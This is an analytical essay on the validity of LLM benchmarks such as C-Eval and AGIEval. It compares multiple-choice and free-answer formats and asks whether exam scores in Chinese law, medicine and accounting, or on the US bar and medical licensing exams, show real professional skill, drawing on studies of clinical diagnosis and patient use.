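Multiple choice takes little work to grade, and two programs scoring the same letter answers will always agree. Defenders can also argue that inflated scores don't matter much if the best model still ranks first. Balepur and colleagues criticize the format but don't want to abandon it, partly because human ratings of open-ended answers are subjective and hard to reproduce.

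Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it was in 2023. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and that even a small matching model worked well on MATH. Multiple choice still suits C-Eval's private answer key, because the C-Eval site only has to compare letters. With free answers, its organisers would have to run a matching model on every submission.

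AGIEval allows a small test of the argument about rankings because it has gaokao mathematics questions in both formats. The same three models were tested on each format, though with different questions.

| Prompt | Format | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, answer only | Multiple choice | 28.2 | 36.5 | 47.0 |
| | Fill in the blank | 17.0 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Zero-shot, with reasoning | Multiple choice | 28.8 | 33.3 | 50.7 |
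| | Fill in the blank | 4.2 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| Few-shot, answer only | Multiple choice | 27.6 | 31.3 | 39.9 |
| | Fill in the blank | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Few-shot, with reasoning | Multiple choice | 33.1 | 31.6 | 49.0 |
| | Fill in the blank | 5.9 | 8.5 | 16.1 |

GPT-4 came first in both formats in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it got one fewer fill-in question right than text-davinci-003. The order of the two weaker models was less stable, but there are only 118 fill-in questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

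Larger studies also find that big differences between models persist when the method changes, while small ones may not. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models before and after removing flawed questions. Removing questions with shortcuts left the order unchanged. Removing questions with at least two writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The top four models had been within two points of one another, and the weakest models stayed at the bottom.

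That audit kept the multiple-choice format throughout. When Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice with free answers, the rankings of several models changed significantly. They also found that benchmarks close to saturation had more room for improvement without the options. Multiple choice is therefore adequate for separating a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor way to choose between models with similar scores. The three best published C-Eval scores are within 0.3 points of one another, so the order of those models might well change if they had to answer without options.

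## What do the law, medicine and accounting questions cover?

C-Eval has seven subjects in law, medicine and accounting. Together they have 2,410 questions, about 17% of the benchmark:

- **Law:** a university course (250 questions) and the lawyers' qualifying exam (243)
- **Medicine:** university courses in basic medicine (199) and clinical medicine (227), and the physicians' licensing exam (497)
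- **Accounting:** the exams for accountants and tax accountants (497 each)

AGIEval covers law but not medicine or accounting. Its Chinese lawyers' exam, which about 820,000 people take each year, is its only professional licensing exam. Zhong and colleagues write that the exam lets them test "professional legal expertise and ethical judgment", but both are hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

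### Scores in the professional subjects

The table lists C-Eval's 12 professional subjects, with the 2023 scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the test split. The models saw no examples in the prompts and were asked only for the answer.

| Exam | Questions | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 448 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 14.6 |
| Physician | 497 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 16.2 |
| Tour guide | 300 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 15.4 |
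| Metrology engineer | 248 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 9.6 |
| Accountant | 497 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 17.1 |
| Civil servant | 481 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 16.7 |
| Environmental impact engineer | 317 | 59.4 | 52.0 | 7.4 |
| Urban and rural planner | 469 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 10.1 |
| Tax accountant | 497 | 56.0 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| Legal professional | 243 | 55.3 | 40.5 | 14.8 |
| Electrical engineer | 381 | 48.7 | 38.9 | 9.8 |
| Fire engineer | 318 | 45.0 | 41.5 | 3.5 |

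GPT-4's professional scores range over almost 40 points, so their average of 62.2% is a poor guide to its score in any one profession. Its lead over ChatGPT was at least 14 points in teaching, medicine, law, accounting, tour guiding and the civil service, but about ten or less in engineering and planning. In fire engineering, the lead is small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason for the smaller leads is that the engineering exams test figures and rules from Chinese technical standards. Even a stronger model can't work out a distance that a fire code prescribes if it hasn't learned the code.

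The professional exams were not clearly harder for GPT-4 than university courses in the same field. It scored 56.1% on the law course, almost the same as on the lawyers' exam. Its score on the physicians' exam was between its scores in basic medicine (78.9%) and clinical medicine (70.5%). In education, it scored 84.5% on the professional exam and 67.4% on the university course.

### Did GPT-4 reach the pass marks?

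Accountants and lawyers in China both need 60% to pass their exams. GPT-4 scored 63.4% on C-Eval's accounting questions and 55.3% on its legal ones. The test split has about 443 accounting questions and 215 legal ones, which gives 95% margins of 4.5 and 6.6 points. Both scores are within their margins of 60%, so they don't show whether GPT-4 is above or below the pass mark, even on C-Eval's own questions.

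The real accountants' exam is also several exams. 中注协's *2026年注册会计师全国统一考试报名简章*, the registration notice from the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants, lists six papers in the first stage:

- accounting
- auditing
- financial and cost management
- corporate strategy and risk management
- economic law
- tax law

The six papers take 14 hours in total. Candidates need 60 marks out of 100 in each, and have five years to pass them all. They then take a seven-hour test of overall professional ability, in two parts. The exam software offers eight methods of typing Chinese, which suggests that candidates have to write some of their answers.

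C-Eval has only one accuracy figure for all its accounting questions. A candidate who scored 75% on four of the six exam papers and 40% on the other two would fail, even though their average of 63.3% would be almost exactly GPT-4's score. C-Eval doesn't label its questions by paper, so developers can't easily check whether a model has this kind of weakness.

Current models score much further above 60%. Even the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 89.8% on the accounting questions in the validation split. It is therefore unlikely to fail on the same kind of question, but the score doesn't measure how it would do in the written parts.

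The lawyers' exam also has no single fixed pass mark. The justice ministry announces the mark with the results, and some candidates qualify under a lower one. A pass mark would mean even less for the civil service exam, because candidates compete for a limited number of posts.

### What the lawyers' exam loses in a benchmark

The lawyers' exam has two stages. The Shanghai justice bureau's notice to candidates, *2025年国家统一法律职业资格考试上海考区公告* (2025), schedules two three-hour papers in September and a four-hour written paper in October. Only people who passed the first stage that year or the year before can take the written paper.

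The marks in the table below come from 吳英志 (2022), in *中國大陸國家統一法律職業資格考試準備經驗談*, an account by a Taiwanese lawyer who passed the exam in 2021.

| Stage | Questions | Marks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, two papers | 100 with one right answer, worth 1 mark each | 100 | 180 out of 300 for the whole stage |
| | 100 that can have several right answers, worth 2 marks each | 200 | |
| Second stage, one paper | Case analysis, legal documents and essays | 180 | 108 out of 180 |

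C-Eval's format matches only the first row, because Huang and colleagues require each question to have exactly one right answer. Such questions carry 100 of the 480 marks in the two stages, or 21%. A candidate who answered only these questions, all correctly, would get 100 of the first stage's 300 marks and fail it.

The missing first-stage questions are harder to guess. Without partial credit, a random combination of letters earns marks only once in 15 tries. Guessing at random through both papers would then earn:

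- Questions with one right answer: 100 × 1 × 1/4 = 25 marks
- The other questions: 100 × 2 × 1/15 = 13.3 marks
- Total: 38.3 out of 300, or 13%

Guessing scores 25% on C-Eval. Both guessing and partial knowledge score lower in the real exam. A candidate who judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right on 0.9⁴ = 66% of the questions.

AGIEval's original law questions are closer to the real exam because many of them have several right answers. GPT-4's answer-only scores on them, between 31% and 41%, suggest that in 2023 it was well short of passing the first stage, whereas its C-Eval score suggests it would have narrowly failed. The AGIEval scores may be somewhat too low if the prompt didn't make clear that GPT-4 could give several letters, but the real exam gives double marks for questions with several right answers. Version 1.1 of AGIEval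 has only single-answer questions, so it no longer provides this check.

Neither benchmark has anything like the second stage, where candidates can look up laws on the exam computer and so don't need to remember every article. They have to find the relevant rule, apply it to the facts and write out the result. The first stage is closed-book, and so is C-Eval when the tester gives the model no legal texts. A model could therefore do badly on C-Eval because it has forgotten an article, but do well in a written case where it can read that article. It could just as easily do well on C-Eval and badly in the written case.

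The case questions can also require skills that a multiple-choice answer can't show. 吳英志 recommends practising several types, including those that require candidates to correct procedural errors or set out competing views. If lawyers disagree about a point, exam candidates can earn marks for explaining both positions. C-Eval could only test which position a textbook prefers, or leave the point out.

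According to 吳英志, the authorities also don't publish the current exam's questions or answers, so the C-Eval team could not have downloaded recent official questions with an official answer key. China introduced this exam in 2018 to replace an earlier one, and the official questions in AGIEval's source dataset stop in 2017.

Medicine loses more than written answers. China's physicians have to pass a practical exam as well as a written one. A national-style test for medical students, whose outline Shenzhen University's medical school has on its website, gives an idea of what a practical exam involves. Students go through six stations of ten minutes each:

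| Stations | Task | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Take a history from an actor playing a patient | 40 |
| 3 and 4 | Examine a person | 30 |
| 5 and 6 | Carry out basic procedures on a training model | 30 |

About 15% of the marks depend on communication and care for the patient. A language model can't examine anyone, but it could take a history in writing, which would test something C-Eval's questions leave out. Deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order is a large part of a diagnosis, but the question about the comatose man, for example, gives the candidate his age, the length of the coma and three blood readings at the start.

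### How much can one subject score show?

C-Eval's lawyers' exam has 215 questions in the test split and 23 in the validation split. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margins are:

- Test split: 5.3 points
- Validation split: 16.3 points

On the validation split, one question is worth 4.3 percentage points, so a model whose legal score rises from 78% to 87% has answered two more questions correctly. Huang and colleagues warn against tracking single subjects on this split and report only its overall average.

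The test split has 215 questions, about as many as the 200 in the first stage of the real exam, so luck also affects human candidates' marks a fair amount. A licensing exam has to separate people who know enough from people who don't. The test split's length is a problem mainly because developers often want to detect a difference of two or three points between models, which takes more than 215 questions.

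Adding the university law course brings the total to 436 test questions and reduces the margin to 3.8 points. AGIEval has a smaller margin of 2.5 points for each of its two law tasks. MMCU has 3,695 law questions and a margin of 1.3 points, but its answers are public, so a high score is more likely to come from contamination. A larger set also doesn't correct for questions with the wrong format or an outdated answer key.

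The real exam's first stage covers 18 areas of law, from constitutional law and legal history to intellectual property and employment. If C-Eval's questions were spread evenly over these areas, the test split would have about 12 in each, too few to show much about whether a model understands Chinese employment law, for example.

The opposite problem affects the overall average, where each subject has a weight of 1/52. If a model's score on the lawyers' exam falls by ten points, its average falls by only 0.19 points. That is within the average's margin of error, so a serious loss of legal knowledge could go unnoticed. In AGIEval, a ten-point fall in one of the law tasks lowers the average over 20 tasks by 0.5 points.

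Nor does a high average guarantee a high score in law. Suppose a model averages 93% on C-Eval, roughly the level of the best current models, but only just reaches 60% on the lawyers' exam. Its other 51 subjects would need an average of:

(52 × 93 − 60) / 51 = 93.6%

The weak subject would not show in the average, which is usually the only score developers publish. Such an uneven result is unlikely, because subject scores tend to rise together, but only the subject score can rule it out.

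### When the law changes and the key does not

An answer key can also go out of date. Since 1 July 2024, China's revised Company Law has required shareholders in a limited liability company to pay in their promised capital within five years of the company's founding. Before that, the law let most companies choose their own deadline. In a mock exam from 2022, the correct answer could be that the law sets no general time limit, but a model that gives that answer today is wrong. This rule could come up in the exams for both lawyers and accountants, since accountants take a paper in economic law.

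AGIEval's law questions are older, and some may predate 1 October 2017, when China extended the general time limit for bringing a civil claim from two years to three. The answer key might therefore be wrong under current law for a question about a claim brought two and a half years after the time limit starts to run.

The real exams avoid this problem with regular updates. 中注协 bases the 2026 accountants' exam on a syllabus for that year. 吳英志's recommended books for future lawyers include a guide to the laws added to the 2021 syllabus. C-Eval has no regular updates, and its standard prompt doesn't specify which year's law to apply.

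An outdated answer key penalises a model that has learned the new rule and rewards one that remembers the old rule or has memorised the key. If 10% of the answers for the lawyers' exam were out of date, a model with perfect knowledge of current law would score 90% in that subject, and its average across the 52 subjects would be 0.19 points too low. If 5% of the answers were out of date in all four law and accounting subjects, the loss would be 4 × 5/52, or 0.38 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and third-best published C-Eval scores.

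These percentages are only illustrations. To find the real ones, lawyers and accountants would have to mark the questions whose answers have changed. Testers could then compare a model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest. They could also tell the model to apply the law of 2022 in one prompt and current law in another. If it gave the old answer to the first and the new answer to the second, that would be better evidence of its knowledge than either answer alone.

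The effect on rankings is probably smaller than on scores, because most new models will have been trained on the same new laws. The effect matters more in comparisons between an old model and a new one. Part of the new model's improvement may be hidden because its up-to-date answers count as mistakes under the answer key.

### Asking for an explanation

Some Chinese benchmarks focus on professional exams and require models to do more than pick an option. In *ExplainCPE*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the pharmacist licensing exam and asked models to explain their answers. They collected over 7,000 five-option questions from websites and exercise books, and tested the models on 189 official ones from 2020 and 2021.

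They also had specialists check part of the answer key, which the C-Eval team doesn't report doing. Three doctoral students with hospital training reviewed 320 of the questions and judged 318 of the answers and 317 of the explanations correct. Both error rates are under 1%, which is reassuring, and the material came from sources similar to C-Eval's. We can't infer from this the error rate in law or accounting, where answers may go out of date faster.

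Accuracy on the pharmacists' test is close to accuracy on C-Eval's physicians' exam. GPT-4 scored 75.7% on the pharmacists' test and 75.6% on the physicians' exam, ChatGPT scored 54.5% and 59.4%, and ChatGLM-6B scored 29.1% and, with five examples in the prompt, 34.8%. The pharmacists' questions have five options and the physicians' have four. If the models guessed at random on every question they couldn't answer, GPT-4 could answer about 70% of the pharmacists' questions and 67% of the physicians' without guessing, and ChatGPT 43% and 46%. Both tests rank the three models in the same order, so the pharmacists' test adds nothing to the ranking.

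A model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one question, a 65-year-old woman is having her second round of chemotherapy for breast cancer, and the candidate must say which anti-nausea drug is prohibited. The answer is metoclopramide, because she has breast cancer. GPT-4 chose it, but explained that the drug is unsuitable for people over 65. This answer would get full marks on C-Eval. A pharmacist who followed the explanation might withhold the drug from an older patient who could take it, or give it to a younger woman with breast cancer.

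ChatGPT chose ondansetron, on the grounds that it is unsuitable for patients who have liver problems or are pregnant. Nothing in the question indicates that either applies to this woman.

Li and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate the explanations. They also measured word overlap with the official explanation using ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the ratings, out of 5, for correctness and for how well-formed the text was.

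| Model | Well-formed, human rating | Correct, human rating | Correct, GPT-4's rating | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.99 | 4.03 | 4.42 | 0.384 |
| ChatGPT | 4.99 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 0.341 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.48 | 2.05 | 3.06 | 0.315 |

Human raters found ChatGPT's explanations as well-formed as GPT-4's but clearly less correct, so a reader without medical training would have had trouble spotting the difference from the style. As a rater, GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order as the humans did but gave higher scores, especially to the weakest model. Word overlap was the least sensitive to differences between models. ChatGLM-6B's overlap score was 82% of GPT-4's, although its correctness rating was only about half as high.

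### Asking for a free answer

That weakness affects a broader benchmark, CG-Eval. Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models*, wrote 11,000 questions in six categories, three of which are the exams for physicians, lawyers and accountants. In these three, the model has to define a term or give a short answer. The prompt tells it roughly how long the reference answer is, and a program compares the two texts:

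Gscore = 0.2 × BLEU-4 + 0.25 × ROUGE-2 + 0.25 × chrF + 0.3 × semantic similarity

BLEU-4, ROUGE-2 and chrF measure how many short sequences of words or characters the two texts share. For semantic similarity, another model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how similar the lists are.

This removes the clues in the options but makes the marking less reliable. On the time limit for civil claims, again, a model might reply "the limitation period is two years" when the reference answer is three. In Chinese, the two answers share eight of their nine characters and six of their eight pairs of neighbouring characters. The wrong answer would score well on all the overlap measures, even though a lawyer who relied on it could misjudge whether a client still had time to sue. A correct answer in different words might score lower.

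CG-Eval ranks the four models in the table differently from C-Eval. The differences are hard to interpret, partly because some of the C-Eval scores are for base models, while CG-Eval tested versions trained for conversation.

| Model | C-Eval | CG-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 71.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 67.2 | 28.9 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 51.7 | 28.9 |

GPT-4 ranked first among the 19 models on CG-Eval, ahead of Chinese models that beat it on C-Eval. ChatGLM3-6B scored more than 15 points higher than its predecessor on C-Eval, but the two were level on CG-Eval. The newer model may have improved at exam questions but not at writing answers. The marking may also have been too crude to detect an improvement, since all 19 models were within 12.4 points of one another. The overall Gscore covers mathematics, science and the humanities too, so it doesn't measure professional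 knowledge alone.

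## Does passing a professional exam show professional skill?

Passing a professional exam is weaker evidence of professional skill in a language model than in a person. The exam tests only part of what a professional needs, and most human candidates have learned much of the rest elsewhere. Even a near-perfect score doesn't show whether a model has those other skills. Tests of actual work suggest that the best models of 2026 have many of them.

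### What a pass implies about a person

No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* makes the point that a test score means nothing by itself, and that only the inferences people draw from it matter. A firm that hires someone because they passed the accountants' exam relies on four premises:

1. The mark reflects what the candidate knows, and not luck or a leaked paper.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the knowledge that the job requires.
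3. Someone with this knowledge also has the necessary skills that the exam leaves out.
4. The candidate can use both when a problem arrives in an untidy form, with facts missing and no options to choose from.

The first two can hold for a model as well as for a person if contamination is small and the questions cover the field.

The premise about untested skills depends on how people learn, so it is less secure for a model. In China, a medical graduate works for a year under a licensed doctor before taking the physicians' exam, and a law graduate who has passed the lawyers' exam spends a year in a law firm before practising. Candidates also have basic abilities that examiners don't bother to test. Anyone who can choose the right treatment for pancreatitis can also see whether a blood value is above the normal range printed beside it. Training on text doesn't guarantee that a model has both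 abilities, so it could pass the exam and still fail at a trivial task.

People are also better prepared for messy problems. A doctor who knows which symptoms matter has learned to ask about any that a patient forgets to mention. It would take an experiment to show whether a model does the same.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to language model benchmarks and distinguish several aspects, including these:

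- **Content validity:** the tasks cover every important part of the ability.
- **Ecological validity:** the tasks resemble the settings where people will use the ability.
- **Predictive validity:** scores predict later performance.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and less closely with tests of different ones.

C-Eval's law questions have weak content validity as a test of legal practice, since they include no written cases. Their predictive validity is unknown because Huang and colleagues never tested it. Kearns describes convergent and discriminant validity as the core of the original concept. C-Eval offers little evidence of discriminant validity, because a model that does better in one subject usually does better in the others.

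These gaps are common. Bean and Kearns's team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 38% of the benchmarks reused human exams or other existing material, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave margins of uncertainty when comparing results, and just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but even an error of several points would leave a large share of the papers without evidence of validity.

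The review also gives an example of an exam that suits people but can mislead about models. Candidates take the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. For a person, this keeps the focus on mathematical ideas. But a model that gets full marks may still make mistakes with larger numbers, and the exam would not show this.

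### GPT-4 and the American bar exam

The best-known claim about a model passing a professional exam concerns the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced a score "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated version (Tech Brew, 2024). Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the simulation, put the score at 297. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that this is well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI's own figure was 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

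OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a chart that would support it and found one from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's percentile falls when it is compared with a stronger group.

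| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45–48 | 69 | 15 |

For the two estimates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. He took the average for first-time candidates, 287.6, from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, about 62% of first-time candidates score below 298 and about 30% score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is then:

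(62 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 46%

Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results, and this calculation is closer to the second.

For C-Eval, the gap between GPT-4's results on the two halves of the bar exam matters more than its overall percentile. On multiple choice, GPT-4 did better than about two-thirds of the people who passed. On the written half, which is closer to lawyers' daily work, it did worse than about 85% of them. Anyone who judged its legal writing by the multiple-choice result alone would have greatly overestimated it.

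The written result is also the less reliable of the two. Katz, Bommarito and their co-authors compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. They didn't report using the official marking guide or having training as bar exam graders. At first they knew which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would be below the 5th percentile of those who passed. It would still have passed, since its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

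When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But it got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those two scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles, so the percentile depends on the prompt as well as the model.

According to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, is well supported, unlike the claim that it scored in the top 10%. The exact percentile may not matter much. As Martínez notes, a lawyer gains nothing from scoring above the pass mark, so a percentile among people who passed partly reflects how hard they chose to study.

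### Is an exam the wrong question?

Soon after GPT-4's release, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader objection in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay on their blog AI Snake Oil. They accept that the bar exam questions were probably new to the model, but argue that the result still reveals very little about its ability to do legal work. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's task, so a model that has read thousands of them can answer new ones with shallower reasoning than a student needs. They also say that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

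Kapoor and Narayanan wanted researchers to stop asking whether a model can match a professional on an exam. They proposed testing models on real tasks and, above all, studying professionals who use the models.

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation fits GPT-4's uneven bar exam result, but "very little" is too strong. On the same exam, Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. A gain that large is a sign of real improvement, even if nobody can tell from the exam which legal tasks it affects. Kapoor and Narayanan also called it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals. They were judging the models of 2023, and later tests of professional work make that view much harder to hold about later models in general.

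### Diagnosing real patients

Models' scores rose even faster on medical exams. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.65% on official self-assessments for the US medical licensing exam, while GPT-3.5 scored 53.61%. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski writes that in 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, announced a score of 100% on the licensing exam.

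Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested what such exams leave out. They used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients with acute abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one version, the model received all the relevant information at once, as in an exam question. In the other, it received only the patient's account of the illness and had to request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis.

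| Model | All information supplied | Model gathers information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model scored 11 to 13 points lower when it had to ask for information. Four hospital doctors also diagnosed 80 of the patients, with all the information provided. The three German doctors averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor got 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on the same patients.

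The models also failed at tasks that a medical exam wouldn't test. Hager and colleagues showed them test results with the normal range beside each one and asked whether the result was low, normal or high. WizardLM correctly classified only 24.1% of the high results, and Llama 2 Chat only 26.5% of the low ones, both below the 33% expected from guessing. Some of these errors may have come from badly formatted replies, which were common throughout the study. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking WizardLM for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered its accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

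The models tested were open models from 2023, so the study is poor evidence about the models of 2026. The team could not test GPT-4 because privacy rules prevented it from sending patient records to OpenAI or Google. Llama 2 and its medical versions had matched ChatGPT on licensing questions, so the study does show that a model can have exam knowledge without basic clinical competence.

Newer studies have mixed results. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* (2025) found high diagnostic accuracy for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, using data from a single institution. Medical Economics (2026) reports that models with strong exam results handled fewer than half of the tasks in BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical data.

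*MentalHospital* (July 2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, compares 12 models with 8 psychiatric experts and 14 trainees. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees averaged 27 percentage points more than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, and the experts averaged 37 points more. But on subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54), suitability of treatment (3.48 against 2.96) and expressed empathy. The experts scored higher for interviewing patients (4.25 against 3.72), a skill that written exam questions don't test because they already include the patient's information.

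### Giving the model to a patient

People may also fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to give it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK, recruited between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

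The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. In conversation with participants, they did worse.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were worse still. Fewer than 34.5% of those using a model named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

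Part of the loss occurred during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 participants added symptoms later. Models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

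The second loss came when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people, because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists.

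Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these failures. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on them and its users' success. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than these cases because some scenarios had only 6 to 11 matching questions, too few to measure a model's knowledge of a condition.

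Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When a second model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on each scenario barely predicted those of real participants.

Medical licensing exams aren't meant to measure how well patients understand their doctor's advice. But doctors have to get the relevant facts from patients and make sure they understand the advice, and are trained to do both. In the trial, GPT-4o and the other two models often failed at this in 2024.

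Newer models give better answers. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, which it released less than a year after the trial began. Bean and colleagues expected such gains but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models.

Doctors have also had trouble making use of a model's knowledge. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians. Those without GPT-4 scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning, those with it scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment during routine care. Kapoor and Narayanan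 had called for this kind of study because it measures what happens when professionals use the tool at work.

### Replacing the right answer

Hager and colleagues changed the whole task, so it is hard to say what went wrong. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made only one change to 100 exam questions from MedQA, replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice in 68 of them.

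| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

All six models in the study lost marks. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 8.8 points, but because the study used only 68 questions, the 95% interval for that fall is wide, from about 3 to 19 points.

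Bedi and colleagues interpret a fall in score as a sign that a model was matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible for Llama, which lost almost half its marks, although the wording of the new option may also have biased some models. The team didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell how many marks a competent person would lose. The results suggest that exam scores overstated the medical reasoning of ordinary chat models in early 2025, but less so for reasoning models, which have since become the norm.

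### The case for and against medical exams

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues argue in the journal *NEJM AI* that the field should stop using medical exams as its standard. In the Science News interview *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji says researchers choose exams mainly because they are easy to obtain. The article cites a review that found only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. Raji would instead start by asking clinicians how they do their jobs, collecting real queries from trial runs, and having hospitals share anonymised records of how staff use the tools.

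Exam knowledge may be necessary for professional skill even if it isn't sufficient. A doctor who has never heard of pancreatitis can't diagnose it. If so, a low score rules a model out, as GPT-3.5's bar exam result arguably did, and using an exam to screen out weak models saves clinicians the time of evaluating them. This argument is less persuasive for models that can look up what they don't know.

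Another reply is that exam scores track general capability, so a higher score makes better professional work more likely even if the exam contains none of that work. On this basis, it is reasonable to expect GPT-4 to be a better legal assistant than GPT-3.5. But this doesn't tell us what level of skill a given score represents, and it helps least when two models have nearly the same score.

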